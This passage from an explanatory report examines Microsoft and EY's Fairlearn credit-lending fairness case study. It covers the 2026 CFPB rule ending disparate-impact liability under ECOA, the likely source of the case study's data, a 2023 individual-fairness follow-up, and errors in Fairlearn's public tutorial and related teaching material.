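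Two groups of plaintiffs have sued. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first case in Washington on 27 May. They argue that ECOA itself permits disparate-impact claims, so the CFPB had no authority to eliminate them. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule remains in force while the case proceeds. Judge Beryl Howell set a briefing schedule that runs to 12 January 2027, so a decision before then is unlikely. According to the blog, the dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

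The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the other case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

### What the rule changes for a lender

The new commentary doesn't mention fairness constraints in training, so its consequences for Fairlearn's methods have to be inferred. Before the rule, a lender could face a claim over either a gap or an attempt to remove it. The gap alone now carries much less federal risk, but trying to remove it may be as risky as before. Suppose the initial model would have approved a creditworthy woman, but the grid search model rejects her. She could argue that the lender used her other characteristics as proxies for her sex, intending to help men. The lender could reply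 that it wanted equal error rates and didn't intend to favour anyone, but its training records would show that it penalized mistakes about men and women differently.

Enforcement has changed in the same direction. The CFPB will no longer use disparate impact under ECOA, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which oversees many nonbank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

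Some lenders still have a legal reason to look for a less discriminatory model. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over many home loans. New Jersey recently adopted rules that expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois also have strong laws. The CFPB expects these other laws to limit its rule's effect, and a court could also set the rule aside.

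A lender in New Jersey could therefore face a state claim if it leaves the gap in place and a federal claim if it uses applicants' sex to close the gap. Its safest course is probably to train several models without sex as an input, compare their error rates by sex where it lawfully has the data, and choose one with a small gap, though someone could still object that sex influenced the choice.

Measuring the gap carries less risk than changing the model because it doesn't change the decision on any application. But some lenders may stop measuring it, and the CFPB lists savings on statistical testing and on evaluating alternatives among the benefits of its rule. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders that don't know their applicants' protected characteristics could still estimate them from other information to check their compliance. The CFPB declined to address the question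 in the regulation.

The rule also limits "special purpose credit programs", which ECOA allows for people who could not otherwise get credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use sex, race, color or national origin to decide who is eligible for these programs. Kumar and colleagues had suggested them for lenders reluctant to alter their main models.

### Model-risk guidance

Separately from discrimination law, bank supervisors expect lenders to check their models. Dudík and colleagues cite two examples of such guidance, SR 11-7 in the United States and E-23 in Canada. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It calls for sound development, effective validation and independent review of models. Supervisors revise their guidance from time to time, so a lender would need to check the current versions.

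Kumar and colleagues say that SR 11-7 does not explicitly mention discrimination. However, the head of the Comptroller's office suggested in 2016 that ECOA violations could count as a model risk. In the case study, an independent reviewer would have reason to question the assumed cost ratio, how Dudík and colleagues chose model 7, and the missing data on rejected applicants, since all three affect how much money the lender would make or lose.

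## How the case study was announced, rerun and taught

Microsoft has published three different sets of figures about its work with EY. In May 2020, four months before the white paper, Microsoft reported that EY had tried Fairlearn on a model for automated lending decisions. In March 2021, Minsoo and Sameki (2021) gave other figures in *Model understanding with Azure Machine Learning*, a post for users of Microsoft's cloud service. Sameki also co-wrote the white paper.

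| | Gap between men and women | Before | After | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2020 | Positive loan decisions | 15.3 points | 0.43 points | Mortgage data from banks |
| White paper, September 2020 | FPR, with men worse off | 8 points | 1 point | Loan applications |
| Minsoo and Sameki, March 2021 | "Accuracy disparity" | 7% | Under 0.5% | Mortgage data |

These are different measures. A gap in positive decisions is presumably a gap in approval rates among all applicants, not only those who would repay. Microsoft does not mention which sex did better. Accuracy disparity is presumably the difference in the share of correct decisions. The public documents don't explain how the figures relate, so nobody outside the two companies can fully reconcile them.

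By this report's own calculations, which use the default rates estimated earlier (about 7% for women and 10% for men), the white paper's initial model makes the right decision for 72% of women and 65% of men. Separate thresholds cut that gap from about 7 points to about 0.2. Minsoo and Sameki may therefore be describing the white paper's own model. The May 2020 pilot must have used a different model, threshold or dataset, because the white paper's initial approval rates differ by only about 9 points and no plausible default rates would raise that to 15.3. The pilot's fall from 15.3 to 0.43 is therefore not the white paper's result.

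Minsoo and Sameki's own demonstration could add to the confusion, because its result looks a lot like the May 2020 one but doesn't come from EY's data. They present it as a loan scenario, but the data come from the 1994 US census, and they ask readers to imagine that the label records whether someone repaid a loan. Unlike the white paper's model, theirs uses sex as an input. It approves men at a higher rate than women, by 18.3 points in one passage and 18.8 in another, and mitigation reduces the gap to 0.412.

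### The data may be public after all

The white paper's dataset is probably a well-known public file of loan records that the consumer lender Home Credit released for a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists. Shahsavarifar and colleagues used part of that file in the 2023 follow-up. According to Fairlearn's tutorial, however, the white paper's dataset is not publicly available.

The full Home Credit file closely fits the white paper's description. SmirkyGraphs, a programmer who published an exploration of the data, lists 307,511 applications and 122 columns. One column is the outcome, which leaves 121 features, the same number as in the white paper. NYC Data Science Academy's *Prediction of Credit Default Risk* gives the same dimensions. The columns cover family status, credit bureau enquiries and details of the applicant's building, similar to the white paper's categories.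 In the file, 8.1% of applicants defaulted.

The white paper's confidence intervals allow a stricter test. As calculated earlier, their widths imply that the test data contained about 28,500 men who repaid and 3,200 who defaulted. The Kaggle file has 94,404 men who repaid and 10,655 who defaulted, and 30% of those is about 28,300 and 3,200. Allowing for rounding, the file's counts for women and men are consistent with all 18 intervals around the white paper's FPRs and FNRs.

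Some evidence counts against the match. Dudík and colleagues mention postal codes, while the Kaggle file has only ratings and population figures for the applicant's region. The count of 121 matches only if it includes sex and an application number. Home Credit's file also contains cash loans and revolving credit, while EY's data has been described as mortgage data. The identification is an inference, but the interval widths would be a remarkable coincidence if it were wrong.

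If the identification is right, 7.0% of the women and 10.1% of the men defaulted, which confirms the earlier estimates. Anyone could also try to test the identification by rerunning the initial model, which should produce false positive rates near 0.27 for women and 0.35 for men. Clearly different rates would count against the identification. Dudík and colleagues list their LightGBM settings and describe how they split the data, but they don't give their code, the random seed or the details of the grid search.

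### The 2023 follow-up

Shahsavarifar and colleagues studied individual fairness, the idea that similar applicants should get similar decisions, rather than gaps between groups. They used 52,588 of Home Credit's records and 29 features. They set aside 8,501 records to learn which applicants count as similar, trained their models on another 23,145 and tested them on the remaining 20,942. Defaulters make up about half of the training records and 19% of the test records (calculated from their counts), so the share of defaulters in their sample is very different from that in the full file.

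They tried two methods. Sensitive subspace robustness (SenSR) searches during training for altered versions of an applicant that still count as similar but that the model handles badly, then trains the model to handle them better. This requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, so they used a neural network. Individually fair gradient boosting (IFGB) looks for such cases only among the applicants already in the training data, so it can work with decision trees.

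| | Neural network | With SenSR | Decision trees | With IFGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, men minus women (points) | 5.28 | 5.17 | 5.57 | 5.94 |
| FNR, men minus women (points) | −4.79 | −3.12 | −4.79 | −5.04 |
| Weighted error rate (calculated) | 37.3% | 37.8% | 36.6% | 38.1% |

Before mitigation, both models have gaps in the same directions as the white paper's initial model. Mitigation leaves the FPR gap almost unchanged. Shahsavarifar and colleagues conclude that their methods do not make group fairness worse, which is roughly true, although both gaps grew slightly with IFGB. Lenders who chose these methods as the legally safer option would not get the improvement that grid search achieved.

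The evidence on individual fairness is also weaker than it looks. Shahsavarifar and colleagues report that similar applicants more often got the same decision after mitigation. But they judged similarity with the same measure they had used to train the models, so the test can't show whether that measure was a good one. They suggest that a lender could first reduce the gap between groups and then apply SenSR or IFGB, but the first step would raise the legal questions about grid search again.

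### Fairlearn's public tutorial

Fairlearn's *Credit Loan Decisions* tutorial is an attempt to replicate the white paper with data that anyone can download. The tutorial uses 2005 records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. About 60% are women, and 22% defaulted on their next payment, which stands in for defaulting on a loan.

The tutorial adds an invented feature called "Interest", meant to represent an interest rate. The code in Fairlearn draws a random number for each client from a bell curve, centred on 0 for clients who paid and on 2 for those who defaulted. The standard deviation is 1 for men and 2 for women. The tutorial's stated reason for the difference is an assumption that banks have historically lent mainly to men and so are less certain about women.

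The feature gives away much of the answer that the model is supposed to predict, and it does so less reliably for women. Suppose a lender looked only at Interest and rejected everyone above 1, the midpoint between the two centres. It would wrongly reject 16% of creditworthy men and wrongly approve 16% of the men who default. For women, both figures would be 31%. (This calculation is not in the tutorial.)

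Women in the tutorial therefore have higher rates of both errors. In the white paper, creditworthy men were rejected more often than creditworthy women, so the tutorial reverses the main finding it sets out to replicate. It seems the tutorial was written with a different case in mind. It begins with the complaints in 2019 that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men, and it predicts that its own model will treat women the same way.

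The tutorial's initial model has an overall FPR of 0.208 and an FNR of 0.189. According to the tutorial, the reduction method lowered women's FPR to 0.227 and raised men's FNR to 0.161. So women's initial FPR must have been above 0.227 and men's initial FNR below 0.161. Given the overall rates and the share of women, men's initial FPR was therefore below about 0.18 and women's initial FNR above about 0.2.

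| | Initial model | Separate thresholds | Chosen reduction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR gap | At least about 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.082 |
| FNR gap | At least about 0.05 | 0.036 | 0.087 |
| Weighted error rate | 0.198 | 0.238 | About 0.20 |

(The initial gaps, the reduction model's gaps and its overall error are calculated from the tutorial's other figures.)

Separate thresholds bring error rates much closer to equal, but the lender makes many more mistakes. Among the 10,500 clients in the test data, it would reject about 510 more people who would have paid and approve about 40 more who default. In the white paper, separate thresholds made decisions almost no worse. The tutorial's model predicts less well for women than for men, so the method has to make decisions about men worse to match.

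The reduction model still has an FPR of 0.227 for women and 0.145 for men, and an FNR of 0.248 for women and 0.161 for men. This is partly because of how the tutorial's authors chose it. They ran ExponentiatedGradient with tolerances of 0.01 and 0.02, which produced 36 individual models, and then picked one in three steps:

1. Set a limit on the weighted error rate, equal to the initial model's rate plus 0.015.
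2. Discard every model above the limit.
3. Choose the remaining model with the smallest equalized odds difference.

The limit is about 0.213, so the same rule would have excluded the model with separate thresholds. The tutorial presents the rule as a way to find the least discriminatory model that still meets the lender's needs. The procedure is sensible, but the authors apply it to the test data and then report the chosen model's results on the same data.

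The tolerance of 0.01 applies only to ExponentiatedGradient's full mixture of models on the training data. The tutorial's authors have a good reason to pick a single model, since a lender may not want random decisions, but they don't warn that this loses the guarantee. A learner could easily conclude from this comparison, wrongly, that reduction methods can't close a gap or that the tolerance failed.

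The claim in Fairlearn's closing discussion that the chosen model "preserves profitability" is also too strong, because it treats the weighted error rate as a measure of profit. In these data, clients who paid outnumber those who defaulted by 3.52 to 1, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Weighting the two error rates equally therefore assumes that a bad loan costs 3.52 times as much as a lost good one, compared with 11.5 times in the white paper. The tutorial has no evidence for the 3.52 ratio.

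Other teaching material repeats the tutorial's version of the problem. DevPath's *Case Study*, a lesson in a commercial course, describes "a clear bias toward male applicants" and higher rates of both kinds of error for women. Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking experiments, reran an earlier Fairlearn notebook on credit card defaults with a different tree-based method and linked it to the white paper.

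### The value of the example for teaching

The white paper explains well why both kinds of error matter, reports uncertainty for every rate, and compares many models on one chart so readers can see the trade-off instead of only the best model. Its main weaknesses as a lesson are that readers can't run it and that it misinterprets the FNR, as discussed earlier. A tutorial based on the Home Credit file could keep these strengths without an invented feature, since the data would presumably already contain a gap between women and men.

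EY's own web summary, *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models*, is a less reliable introduction because Shahsavarifar labels equalized odds "sufficiency", when the usual name is separation. Sufficiency is a different condition, which requires women and men who receive the same decision to default at the same rate. The grid search model comes close to equalized odds but not to sufficiency. At the default rates in the Home Credit file, about 3.4% of the women and about 5.3% of the men it approves would default. A lender that relied on the label could check the wrong condition.

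Shahsavarifar also writes in the summary that an applicant whose predicted probability of default is above a threshold "should get a loan", but under the white paper's rule that applicant would be rejected.

Mistakes like these matter because people often learn a toolkit in a hurry. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues watched practitioners use Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 for the first time. Participants first built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary-school students needed extra tutoring. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits, chose one and tried to apply it, thinking aloud as they worked. Eleven people finished, two of them from finance or fintech.

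Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section and 21 completed all of it. They found that practitioners wanted help applying fairness measures to their own setting and explaining the results to colleagues without technical training. Users also wanted to learn about fairness from the toolkit itself, start quickly and fit the code into their existing work. Some misused the toolkits, largely because their employers gave them little time for fairness work. There were too few interviews to show how common any of this was, and they covered the software as it stood in 2022. But they suggest that many users will rely on a worked example instead of studying the methods behind it.

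More recent papers use other credit datasets, which have their own limits. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) includes the Taiwanese clients, 1,000 German applicants and 8,755 customers of a Central Asian fintech company. *findr* (2026) covers eight public datasets, with default rates from 4% to 40%, but compares people aged 25 or under with everyone else, not women with men. Some of its groups are very small. In one dataset of 1,225 applicants, the younger group is 7.67%, or 94 people, and about 25 of them are defaulters if they default at the average rate. An FNR of 0.30 measured on 25 people has an interval of about ±0.18, more than twice the white paper's initial gap.

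*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) combines two US sources of mortgage data. Lenders' public disclosures give applicants' gender, race and ethnicity, including for people they turned down, but not whether borrowers repaid. Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, publishes repayment records. By linking the two, researchers can compare error rates across real groups, although the outcomes of rejected applicants are still missing.

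Fairlearn has changed since the white paper. Version 0.14, apparently the latest, still contains the tutorial, including advice about the least discriminatory model written before the 2026 change to Regulation B. Fairlearn no longer includes the interactive dashboard that Dudík and colleagues relied on, though Microsoft offers a version in its separate Responsible AI Toolbox. Fairlearn users now compute results by group with a component called MetricFrame and draw their own charts. This suits programmers, but the dashboard was probably more useful for the colleagues without technical training whom participants in Deng and colleagues' study had trouble reaching.
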